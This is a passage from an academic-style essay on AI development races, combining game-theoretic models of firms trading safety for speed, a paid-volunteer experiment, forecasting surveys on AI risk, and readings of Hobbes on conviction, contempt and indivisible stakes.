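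A firm that drops out of the competition still suffers in any catastrophe the others cause, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds*. Her co-author Bueno de Mesquita uses their model to explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while they keep spending billions. Rules that bind everyone would free each firm from the pressure to keep up, so even a selfish firm could want them.

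Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws a harsher conclusion from similar reasoning. He compares the payoff from deploying AGI first with the payoff from letting a rival do it. Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, *π* the probability that it is safe, *D* the cost of a catastrophe and *I* the cost of deployment. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the two payoffs are:

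- *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* for the one who deploys
- −(1 − *π*)*D* for the one who waits

The catastrophe harms both sides equally, so it does not affect the choice between deploying and waiting. Suppose *V* is 10, *π* is one half, *D* is 100 and *I* is 1. Deploying is worth −46 and waiting is worth −50, so each side deploys although both expect a loss. If *D* rises to 1,000, the values become −496 and −500, and deploying is still better by 4. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

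The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that if one side holds back, the other will deploy. If both could hold back and receive a payoff of zero, each would do better by 46 than by deploying. Tan acknowledges that he differs here from Abraham and colleagues, who found that mutual restraint can be stable if a catastrophe would be harmful enough. Their players choose before the race begins, while his are already racing and assume the other will accelerate.

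*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model in which fear can stop a race that is already under way. Two firms decide how quickly to advance while safety research progresses at a steady pace, and they can both pause to let it catch up. If the hazard is low, they race. If it is high, joint pausing is an equilibrium and racing no longer is. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety research favours pausing, though even very fast research does not rule out a race. If this is the better description, self-interest can end a race as well as start one, provided that each firm can see that the other has stopped. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which surveys this work, notes that hidden capabilities make pausing harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite about information because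 the teams in their model choose only once and cannot respond to each other's restraint.

Tan also offers an explanation for why some developers describe racing as a duty. He supposes that each side believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Each side then sees an extra value in deploying first, equal to *D* times the difference in safety it believes exists. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". In the earlier example, a developer that puts its own chance of success at 60 percent and its rival's at 50 percent gains a premium of 10, on top of a profit of 5. The premium grows with *D*, so those who most fear a catastrophe have the most reason to deploy first.

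Tan applies this to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, arguing that all three have justified speeding up by a belief that they would handle AI more safely than others. If Tan is right, a developer can sound like a crusader while only wanting to avoid a catastrophe, as everyone does. His conviction would be a belief about who is competent, which evidence might change. It would not be a transcendent interest in Lloyd's sense, because he would not be ranking anything above survival. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to know whether the developer would stand aside for a rival whose AI he accepted was safer.

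### Sharing the prize

If payoffs cause the danger, changing the payoffs should reduce it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a remedy to the Armstrong model. Under a Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI firms promise in advance to give a large part of any enormous profits to good causes. The winner then has less to gain and the losers get some benefit from the donations, so firms have less reason to take risks to come first.

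Let *τ* be the share of the prize that firms pledge, and let *w* be how bad a firm thinks it is for the money to go to those causes. A *w* of 0 means that the firm values the donations as much as its own winnings, and a *w* of 1 means that it regards them as no better than a disaster. Under the clause, firms behave as if their enmity were

*e*(1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τw*)

If two firms have an enmity of 1 and pledge half the prize to causes they value as much as their own winnings, their effective enmity falls to 0.5. With *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster then drops from 67 to 42 percent with full information, and from 50 percent to zero without information. If they value the causes less (*w* = 0.4), effective enmity falls only to about 0.63, and the chance of disaster with full information is 49 percent. If they pledge the whole prize, the winner and loser get the same, so neither has any reason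 to cut corners.

Bova and colleagues find that firms would often agree to give away a fortune, because a smaller prize that they are likely to live to enjoy can be worth more to them than a bigger one that they probably won't. In their main example, with two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 2, both firms gain by pledging everything as long as *w* is no more than about 0.4. Firms gain more from pledging when the race is more dangerous. At an enmity of 1 and *μ* = 1, each firm can expect only a sixth of the full prize without the clause, so it gains by pledging everything even if it values donated money at little more than a sixth of money it keeps.

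The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so that firms can't leave the sacrifice to others. A firm that learns after signing that it is in the lead will often still want to keep the agreement, unless its lead is big enough to make it completely safe. Enforcement is the weakest point because, as Bova and colleagues concede, a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

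The models also assume that the prize can be divided and that dividing it reduces enmity. This fits a firm that dislikes losing because it wants the money. It fits a government much less well if the government fears a rival's control over the AI, since the winner can donate every dollar of profit and still decide what the AI does. Bova and colleagues say that the prize could stand for market share or economic power instead of profit, but those are harder to give away. A person who thinks that the wrong ideals would triumph might not regard the donations as compensation, and psychologists have studied people who refuse to trade certain values for money. The clause would be a fair test of the payoff-based view, because a generous enough pledge should slow rivals down if they want what the model assumes they want.

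### An experiment with paid volunteers

Models show what perfectly calculating players would do. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han designed an experiment to see what real people would do in a race without any ideology. They based it on an earlier model from *To regulate or not*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in which simulated developers imitate whoever is earning more. Unsafe developers work *v* times as fast as safe ones but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. If the final prize is large and close, developers are collectively better off being safe when the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/*v*, but unsafe behaviour still spreads unless the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3*v*). For example, when unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, racing leaves developers worse off if the risk is between 33 and 78 percent.

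Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that had a 20 percent chance of ending each time. Players earned a few pence per round, more for unsafe moves, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2. A winner who had played unsafe risked losing all their earnings from the race to a setback. The risk rose with the share of unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

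In all, 340 people finished, and the main statistical analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The data did not support the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, but players in both groups chose the unsafe option about 56 percent of the time. They also expected risk preference, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. Players in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time, a modest but statistically significant difference.

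The rules help explain why a maximum risk of 90 percent deterred so few people. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe move can win the whole prize at a risk of only 10 percent. If both players understand this, each has a reason to make one unsafe move, even if they are cautious.

Fernández Domingos and Han also found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds were more than twice as high. This fits the payoff-based view well, since players seem to be matching a rival's speed rather than choosing danger for its own sake. It is not firm evidence of cause and effect, however, because each player's choices depend on everything that has happened in the race. In the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the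 effect was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were further behind were more likely to switch to an unsafe move after a round in which both had played safe. The result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis accounted for each player's opening move, and not significant (*p* = 0.113) when it didn't. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern seems to have disappeared or reversed.

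There is also some reason to doubt that the rules of a race determine how people run it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) finds that language models playing the same game adopted extreme policies, while human players varied much more. They all faced the same payoffs, so something about the players mattered too.

The volunteers had no ideological stake in the outcome. Each competed for £2 against an anonymous stranger, and a setback harmed only the winner. Many still took risks, so people do not need a cause to play unsafe. The experiment did not test how they would have behaved if they had thought their opponent's victory would ruin their country or betray their faith. Every player had a rival, so the experiment also does not measure how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. A closer test of Lloyd's view would pair people who already oppose each other, such as campaigners on two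 sides of a moral dispute, and pay the prize to the winner's cause.

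## The view that disagreement itself starts the fight

AI developers argue, often in public, about how dangerous their work is, whereas the volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment had nothing to argue about. A third reading of Hobbes treats such arguments as a cause of war in themselves. In *Hobbes on the Causes of War*, Abizadeh (2011) reads Hobbes as saying that people fight because they are fearful and easily offended, and that scarcity, natural aggression and a ruthless will to survive are not the main causes. People take disagreement as a sign of contempt, on this reading, and ideologues know how to use this.

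### How an opinion becomes an insult

Hobbes thinks everyone wants others to value him as highly as he values himself. Contradicting someone in public implies that his judgment is poor. In *De Cive*, written before *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that withholding approval from what a man says amounts to silently accusing him of error, and that disagreeing with him on many points amounts to treating him as a fool. As evidence, he says there are "no Warres so sharply wag'd as between Sects of the same Religion".

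*Leviathan* lists "a different opinion", along with a word and a smile, among the trifles that people fight over. Bejan (2022) explains in *Hobbes against hate speech* why contempt can hurt more than hatred. A man who calls his enemy evil at least admits that the enemy has power, but a man who despises someone treats him as not worth considering. The victim then tries to make people value him more by publicly hurting the person who slighted him. In the state of nature, he has no court to complain to instead.

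Revenge of this kind can be prudent. *Are Hobbesian States as Passionate as Hobbesian Individuals?* (2023) cites Hobbes's remark that "reputation of power is power", so a person whom others look down on is also easier to attack. A game theorist could easily model that. But Abizadeh thinks even trivial slights can make people irrationally angry, and they may then attack when it does them no good.

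Before *Leviathan*, Hobbes blamed war mainly on vain people who want to dominate others. In *Glory and the Evolution of Hobbes's Disagreement Theory of War*, Abizadeh (2020) argues that *Leviathan* drops this claim and relies instead on the comparisons that everybody makes. The theory therefore applies to modest people too, and Bejan agrees that Hobbes thought them at risk.

Ideologues can direct this anger at people their followers have never met. Bejan recounts Hobbes's complaint that discontented subjects turned "tyrant", which once simply meant a monarch, into a term of abuse. Readers of Greek and Roman authors then learned that they could lawfully kill a king if they first called him a tyrant. Hobbes also says that the English hated Roman Catholicism because they had so often heard people attack it, though they lacked the learning to judge whether it was wrong.

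Abizadeh concludes that both the cause of war and its cure are mainly ideological. The sovereign has to settle what the most disputed words mean, root out subversive doctrines and keep public disagreement to a minimum. It also has to make its subjects care less about glory and fear death more.

### Where Lloyd and Abizadeh differ

Neither Lloyd nor Abizadeh thinks Hobbes's people always put survival first, and Lloyd also gives pride a part in turning differences of opinion into disorder. But she explains rebellion by what the rebels' commitments require of them. A Catholic who believes that God forbids him to obey a heretical king has a reason to rebel even if the king never insults him. The content of the doctrine matters much less in Abizadeh's account. A man who ranks no ideal above his life may still draw his sword on someone who laughs at his church, because he expects to win or is too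 angry to think.

They also have different reasons to expect a remedy to work. An angry man may back down at the sight of soldiers, but threats fail against someone who expects a worse punishment from God. Silence might keep the peace among people who fight only because they are easily offended. Bejan, in *Difference without Disagreement*, finds this idea in *Leviathan*, where Hobbes says that letting Christians follow whichever teacher they like is "perhaps the best" arrangement, if it is "without contention". Bejan argues that Hobbes would have let people worship differently as long as they did not argue about it, and that he wanted the state to license preachers and ban insults and attempts at conversion.

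A believer who thought it her duty to convert her neighbours could not accept those terms, however courteous everyone was. Hobbes soon gave up on the idea. Bejan notes that in *Behemoth* he condemns any independence in religion as an invitation to sectarian discord. He may have decided that people cannot keep quiet, as Abizadeh's reading would suggest, or that their consciences will not let them, which is closer to Lloyd's reading.

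Abizadeh's theory is less able to explain the many disagreements that never lead to violence. Disagreement seems to become dangerous when people have something else at stake, and then it is hard to call the disagreement the main cause. In the dedication of *De Cive*, Hobbes seems to blame disagreement alone, saying that if moral philosophers had done their work as well as geometers, mankind would enjoy an "Immortall peace". But in *Leviathan* he says that if a theorem about triangles had threatened anyone's power, the people concerned would have burned the geometry books.

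### The same aim and different forecasts

People can disagree about the facts, such as whether humans could control a very capable AI, or about which outcome they want, and either disagreement can occur without the other. Both kinds can give offence, so Abizadeh's theory applies to both, but they lead to different predictions about an AI race.

Suppose that Ada and Ben each run an AI company, both want humanity to survive, and are judging the same project. Each values success at 10, no project at 0 and a disaster at −100. Ada puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent, so her expected value for going ahead is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100, or 8.9. Ben puts the chance at 30 percent and gets 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100, or −23. Ada thinks stopping would be a waste and Ben thinks continuing would be reckless, even though they value every outcome the same.

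Cora runs a third company. She accepts Ben's 30 percent, but she would not much mind if AI replaced humanity, so she values the disaster at only −10.

| Developer | Chance of disaster | Value of a disaster | Expected value of going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1% | −100 | 8.9 |
| Ben | 30% | −100 | −23 |
| Cora | 30% | −10 | 4 |

Ada and Cora both build, so an outsider who sees only their decisions cannot tell them apart. Evidence for Ben's figure could reveal the difference, because Ada would stop if she believed the figure, while Cora already believes it and builds anyway.

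Ada would abandon the project well before her estimate of the chance of disaster reached 30 percent. With her payoffs, the project stops being worthwhile once that chance passes one in eleven, or about 9.1 percent. Suppose a safety test turns up a warning sign that is ten times as likely in a project heading for disaster as in a safe one. Ada starts with odds of disaster of 1 to 99. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, she multiplies those odds by ten. The new odds of 10 to 99 are a probability of about 9.2 percent, so she abandons the project.

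Hobbes's rebels do not fit neatly into either category. Presbyterians and bishops both wanted salvation but disagreed about what God required for it. By this test they disagreed about facts, though no experiment could have settled the question. A transcendent interest can therefore underlie a factual dispute, which is why redescription has a chance of working.

Differing forecasts can also be dangerous among people who share an aim, even without greed, fanaticism or wounded pride. If a project is too risky and five companies assess it independently, each with a one-in-five chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

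### What divides people on AI

Most of the evidence is about forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts disagreed greatly with generalist forecasters about threats to humanity. In April and May 2023 it followed up with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants in two groups. The worried group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records, put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Neither group moved far towards the other. They expected the answer to one of the best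 questions to narrow the gap of about twenty percentage points by only about one.

If the groups in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) had disagreed because they had read different things, weeks of argument should have moved them further. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly go on disagreeing about a probability. The participants had probably started from different assumptions about how the world works, or did not fully trust one another's reasoning. A factual dispute may be as hard to resolve as one about values when the decision to build comes before the evidence that could settle the dispute.

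The groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. The sceptics' median forecast for that period was 30 percent, and the worried group's was 40 percent. The question also covered a major fall in population and very low well-being, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for 2100. Still, much of the disagreement seems to have been about how soon AI could do great harm.

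These 22 people gave their views in 2023, when AI could do far less than it can now, and a forecasting exercise would not have distinguished Ben from Cora anyway. A larger and more recent comparison would not distinguish them either. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked US adults and the staff of Anthropic what they expected from AI. Of these, 39 percent of the adults and 91 percent of the staff expect it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5 percent of US workers, expect it to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then.

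Like Ada and Ben, the two groups reason in much the same way but start from different numbers. In both, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. A Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), says the survey, done in August, covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff. It reports that Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model, which gave median US growth in 2030 of 5.4 percent for the public and 17.1 percent for the staff. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference.

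Anthropic's employees may know more about AI than the public does, but they also chose to work there and stand to gain if the company succeeds. Hobbes's remark about the geometry books gives reason to wonder whether their interests affect their forecasts. The survey also compares only one developer with the public, so it doesn't show what divides rival developers.

Evidence about what people want is more limited. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Forty-eight percent put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes, and 64 percent feared that AI would take jobs, the most common fear in every state. Americans seem to share many hopes and fears about AI, but a list of their hopes is weak evidence of what they would sacrifice for them.

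### Contempt among AI developers

None of these studies measured whether people in the AI industry feel insulted. Accelerationists call their worried opponents "doomers" and "decels", the sort of labelling Hobbes complained about. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company with a very similar stated mission. The rivalry between the two firms might resemble the one between sects of the same religion in *De Cive*, but similar companies also compete for the same customers and engineers, which explains the rivalry at least as well.

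The adversarial collaboration gives some reason to doubt that disagreement alone causes hostility. Its two groups' estimates of the probability that AI would ruin humanity differed by a factor of more than 150, yet they worked together. Hobbes could reply that they had organizers to keep order and no prize to fight over. AI companies competing across borders do have a prize to fight over, and they have no comparable organizer.

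It is also unclear how an insult to one person could move a company or a state to act. *Are Hobbesian States as Passionate as Hobbesian Individuals?* argues that a ruler can wage war for glory only by drawing on feelings that enough of the people already have. Hobbes thinks people do have such feelings, because they resent slights to their nation and their profession as well as to themselves. An engineer might take it personally when a critic calls her field reckless, and a chief executive might use her resentment to keep her working. This is plausible, but showing that it makes anyone race faster would require evidence from inside the companies.

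Payoff-based models can easily handle differing forecasts. The modeller gives Ada and Ben the same payoffs but different probabilities, and the model predicts that one builds and the other does not. Tan's "saviour premium" already works this way.

Contempt is harder to model, because what competitors say during the race can change how much they mind losing it. In the Armstrong model, the two uninformed teams ran no risk at an enmity of 0.5. If a public quarrel raised their enmity to 0.8, each would cut its safety level to 1/(0.8 × 2), or 0.625, and the chance of disaster would rise to 37.5 percent. The modeller can calculate these effects from the formula, but needs other evidence to show that an insult raises enmity, and by how much.

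Hobbes's remedy of silence could do harm if developers mainly disagree about forecasts. They might resent each other less if they stopped contradicting one another in public. But if Ben's company finds the warning sign, Ada will keep building unless he tells her she is wrong.

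## Whether convictions can be written into the payoffs

If a public quarrel makes a developer hate losing, a modeller changes the number for enmity and calculates as before. Game theorists can answer Lloyd in the same way, by assigning a very large payoff to salvation for a believer who cares more about it than about her life. Lloyd replies that no number is large enough for some convictions.

### Weighing reasons and obeying orders

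Venezia thinks Lloyd's believers reason like everyone else, which is a philosopher's version of this answer. Suppose one man keeps the law because he fears the gallows, and his neighbour keeps it because she thinks God wants her to. Both weigh the reasons on each side and do what the balance favours, and the neighbour is unusual only because her religious reason always outweighs the others.

Venezia thinks people who obey an authority do reason differently. He draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that an order replaces a person's other reasons instead of competing with them. A soldier ordered to hold a bridge need not work out whether holding it is wise. Venezia thinks Hobbes understood law this way, because *Leviathan* describes a command as something a person says "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it".

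A person's own payoffs can be a poor guide to their behaviour when they defer to someone else. Suppose an engineer works on a risky AI project because she trusts her chief executive's judgement and has stopped questioning it. She may ignore a rival's offer of double pay, yet stop work the day he tells her to. Her behaviour might be predictable from a model of his payoffs alone, and a model of her own would add little.

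Lloyd's believers judge for themselves what God requires, so Venezia is probably right that they weigh reasons. But a reason that always outweighs the others differs from one that merely has a large weight, and Lloyd's argument about the continuity axiom depends on that difference.

### The continuity axiom

Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. Under the continuity axiom, as Stefánsson states it in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, there is some probability *p* at which she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives her A with probability *p* and C otherwise.

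Imagine a prisoner whom the king will hang in the morning for her faith. She ranks three outcomes in this order:

- She keeps her faith and lives.
- She keeps her faith and dies.
- She betrays her cause.

A friend offers to help her escape. If the plan works, she will live with her faith intact. If the guards catch her, they will torture her until she denounces her fellow believers, and she knows she would break.

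Suppose she would risk the escape if the chance of capture were below one in 1,000, and would refuse if it were higher. A modeller can then assign 0 to living faithfully, −1 to dying and −1,000 to betrayal. When the chance of capture is exactly one in 1,000, the escape has an expected value of −1, the same as hanging. She has a transcendent interest by Lloyd's definition, because she would die for her cause if she had to, but ordinary payoffs can still describe her choices.

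Now suppose she refuses whatever the odds. If she turns down a one-in-1,000 chance of betrayal, betrayal must be more than 1,000 times as bad to her as death, and if she turns down a one-in-a-billion chance, it must be more than a billion times as bad. No number is large enough to account for all her refusals. Her preferences therefore violate the continuity axiom, and no single set of payoffs can represent them.

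Making betrayal infinitely bad doesn't solve the problem. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) describes a doctor with three medicines that all cure a fatal disease but carry different risks of killing the patient: 20 percent, 1 percent and one in a hundred million. If a death is infinitely bad, any chance of one is infinitely bad too. The three medicines then come out equal, although the doctor should obviously choose the safest.

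Lexicographic preference fits the prisoner better. It ranks outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Smith gives each outcome a list of numbers rather than one. For the prisoner, the first number can measure betrayal and the second death, so that living faithfully is (0, 0), dying faithfully is (0, −1) and betrayal is (−1, 0). An escape with a one-in-a-million chance of betrayal is worth (−0.000001, 0). That is worse than (0, −1) because its first number is lower, so she stays and hangs. But if she had to choose between two escape plans, she could still pick the one less likely to end in betrayal.

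Smith notes that such lists can represent people who break the continuity axiom but satisfy the other standard axioms. A mathematical model can therefore represent believers of this kind, but not if it gives each outcome a single number, as the Armstrong model does.

### Small risks to a great cause

Very few people seem to be like the prisoner who refuses every risk. Many mothers would die for their sons but still drive them to birthday parties, despite the small chance of a fatal crash. This suggests that a mother gives her son's life a very large but finite weight.

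Stefánsson considers a similar case, in which someone goes back across the street for a dropped £5 note and risks being hit by a car. He points out that people may not think of the danger at such moments, and that taking such risks does not prove it would be irrational to refuse them. Both points are fair, but they don't help much with forecasting. A forecaster wants to know what people do, and most parents would still drive to the party if reminded of the accident figures.

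People with strictly lexicographic preferences would also behave very oddly. Other goods would matter to them only when two options carried exactly the same risk to their cause, which almost never happens. A developer who put his cause strictly first would give up his fortune and his life to raise its chances by one in a trillion, and he would take a holiday only if the rest made him more useful to it.

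*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) examines three ways someone with an absolute priority might handle risk, and finds a problem with each. If she refuses to take any chance of violating it, she can hardly do anything. If she refuses only when a violation is certain, her priority will almost never affect her decisions, because almost nothing is certain. If she sets a threshold and ignores smaller risks, she may approve two actions separately but have to reject them as a pair. Huemer's example is a court that must never knowingly punish the innocent. Unless it demands absolute certainty, it will almost certainly punish some innocent people over many trials.

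An AI company with a threshold would face the same difficulty. Suppose it refuses to release any model with a 1 percent or greater chance of causing a catastrophe, but accepts a chance of 0.5 percent. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe after twenty such releases is about 9.5 percent. Its investors could get it to accept that risk one release at a time, though it would have rejected the same risk as a single decision. A company that gave catastrophe a large finite weight would have no such reason to accept each release and reject all twenty together, and a strictly lexicographic company would have refused the first one.

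Stefánsson also shows how hard it is to stop making trades after starting. Betrayal often comes in degrees. A believer may keep quiet when others mock her faith, attend the king's church, swear an oath she thinks false, or name a friend to the police. Suppose she will risk a slightly worse outcome for a good enough chance of a slightly better one, and will accept a worse possible outcome in a gamble if its probability falls far enough. Stefánsson proves that repeating the second trade commits her to accepting some small chance of the very worst outcome in return for a slight improvement. She can avoid this only if she stops trading at some line, which might be a false oath for one believer and naming a friend for another. He shows that preferences with such a line can be consistent.

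A few thinkers recommend preferences of this kind. Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule is to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Stefánsson notes that the rule violates continuity, because someone who followed it would never accept a higher risk of catastrophe for the sake of a better future. But Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb, and disaster has a finite payoff in the race model he built with Armstrong and Shulman.

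Someone who puts only finite weight on a cause can still turn down every bribe to abandon it. Suppose that a developer's first billion dollars adds 1 to his payoff, the second adds a half, the third a quarter, and so on, so that no fortune is ever worth 2 to him. If abandoning his cause would lower his payoff by 4, he will refuse any sum to do it, and he may seem to put infinite weight on the cause. But for a large enough sum he would accept almost a 50 percent chance of ruining it, because a 50 percent chance of losing 4 is an expected loss of 2. An observer would therefore learn more about how much weight he puts on the cause from the risks he takes with it than from the bribes he refuses.

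### Enmity above 1

Extending the Armstrong model to enmities above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues left out, lets it represent hatred stronger than the fear of disaster. The figures below for enmities of 2 and 10 come from this extension, not from the original paper, and use the same assumptions, with two teams and *μ* = 1.

At an enmity of 2, a team's own success is worth 1, a disaster 0 and its rival's success −1. If nobody knows any capabilities, the comparison of gains and losses that gave a safety level of 1/(2*e*) still works. Safety falls to 0.25 at an enmity of 2 and to 0.05 at an enmity of 10. The chances of disaster are:

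| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 2 | Enmity 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 78% | 94% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 67% | 67% |

When the teams know everyone's capability, the leader's original rule of setting its safety at Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, works only up to an enmity of 1. Above 1, the runner-up always wants to overtake, because it would prefer even a disaster to the leader's success. But the runner-up cannot cut its safety below zero, so a leader that is 0.2 ahead can keep its safety just under 0.2 and still win. The average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster stays at about 67 percent however far enmity rises above 1.

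Once enmity passes 1.5, two teams are safest when they know everything, which reverses one of the paper's best-known conclusions, that teams are safest when they know least. A leader that can see its lead knows how careful it can be and still win, while teams that know nothing cut almost all their precautions in case they are behind.

Enmity also makes the race less attractive. With two teams, each one's expected payoff before anyone knows who is ahead is *s*(1 − *e*/2), where *s* is the winner's average safety level and *e* is enmity. When *e* is 2, this payoff is zero, the same as for a disaster. When *e* is above 2, it is negative, so each team would prefer a certain disaster to the race. A team that prefers a world without advanced AI to a disaster would then also prefer that world to the race. Bitter enemies might therefore gain more than mild rivals from a treaty that stopped them both,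 if each could be sure that the other had stopped.

Even strong enmity is consistent with the continuity axiom. A team with an enmity of 10 is indifferent between a certain disaster and a gamble that gives it a 90 percent chance of success and its rival a 10 percent chance. If the disaster would kill everyone, this team prefers extinction to its rival's success, but a single set of payoffs can still describe its preferences.

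But the model probably understates the danger at these levels of enmity, because its loser can do nothing after the race ends. A real loser that preferred a disaster to its rival's success would have reason to sabotage the rival's safety work or attack its data centres. A leader that expected this might hurry or strike first.

Threats of shared ruin also stop working. Suppose a government threatens a rival with a war that would ruin both unless the rival gives up its AI project. A rival with an enmity of 0.5 values giving up at 0.5 and ruin at 0, so it may well back down. A rival with an enmity of 2 values giving up at −1, so it would carry on even if ruin were certain. Its own threats to ruin everyone would be easier to believe for the same reason.

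### Stakes that nobody can divide

Conviction might also cause conflict by making compromise impossible. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states ever fight, given that both sides lose something in war that an agreement would save. He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, and any division that gives both more than $30 is better for both than war.

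If the states cannot divide the $100, any agreement leaves one of them with nothing. That state expects to get $30 by fighting, so it fights. Fearon's historical example is the Spanish throne, which the candidates could not share. The dispute over which prince should take it led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870.

Fearon thinks this explanation is logically sound but seldom convincing. States can pay each other or trade concessions on other matters. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. States can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. The two candidates for the Spanish throne could have taken turns as king, although this would have broken so many conventions that neither side could have defended it at home. Fearon therefore thinks the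 obstacle usually lies in domestic politics and similar pressures rather than in the thing at stake.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that indivisible stakes never explain a war by themselves. The two states could toss a coin for the $100, which would give each the same chance of winning as a war but an expected $50 instead of $30. They fight because the loser might refuse to accept the result. Powell compares this with arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards. Hobbes made the same point about arbitrators who have no power to enforce their rulings.

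Promises are hardest to trust when power is about to shift quickly. In a model that Powell takes from Fearon, a declining state that cares enough about the future attacks if its rival's chance of winning a war is about to rise by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the threshold is 25 percentage points. Superintelligence could raise its owner's chance of winning by much more than that. Two governments that agreed on every question of principle might therefore still fight over AI, because neither could trust the other to use it with restraint.

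Other political scientists think indivisible stakes are more important. Powell cites two of them. Ron Hassner finds that people often regard sacred places as impossible to share, and Stacie Goddard argues that the way parties justify their claims while bargaining makes a territory seem indivisible. If Goddard is right, leaders who describe first place in AI as their nation's destiny might find it harder to share later, whatever they believed at first.

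If rivals want something divisible, such as money, the Windfall Clause could help even when they hate each other. If two firms with an enmity of 2 pledged half the prize to causes that both value as much as their own winnings, Bova and colleagues' formula implies that their effective enmity would fall to 1. If neither firm knew its own or its rival's capabilities, this would reduce the chance of disaster from 75 to 50 percent.

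Powell's coin toss is a hard test of Lloyd's view because it can give a believer a reason to bargain even if her preferences are lexicographic, with her cause ranked strictly above her life. She can't reject the toss for leaving her cause to chance, since going to war does that too. If the toss and the war give the cause the same chance of winning, the options tie on what she cares about most. She should then choose the toss because it doesn't risk her life.

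Her reason disappears if agreeing to the toss would itself betray the cause, or if she sees merit in fighting. Some of Hobbes's rebels expected heaven as a reward for rebelling. Fearon allows for this by excluding from his argument states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. Suppose one of his two states values the fight itself at $50. War is then worth $80 to that state and $30 to the other, so no division of the $100 can give both as much as war would. Convictions about how a person must act therefore seem to hinder a bargain more than even strongly held convictions about which outcome is best.

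### How a payoff-based model could be wrong

That extra $50 also illustrates a common complaint about payoff-based models, that they predict nothing if the modeller can add whatever motive fits the outcome. After any war, the modeller can say that one side must have valued fighting for its own sake. He can also say that a developer who raced must have wanted to win, that one who stopped must have feared a disaster, and that someone who died for a cause must have valued it more than his life.

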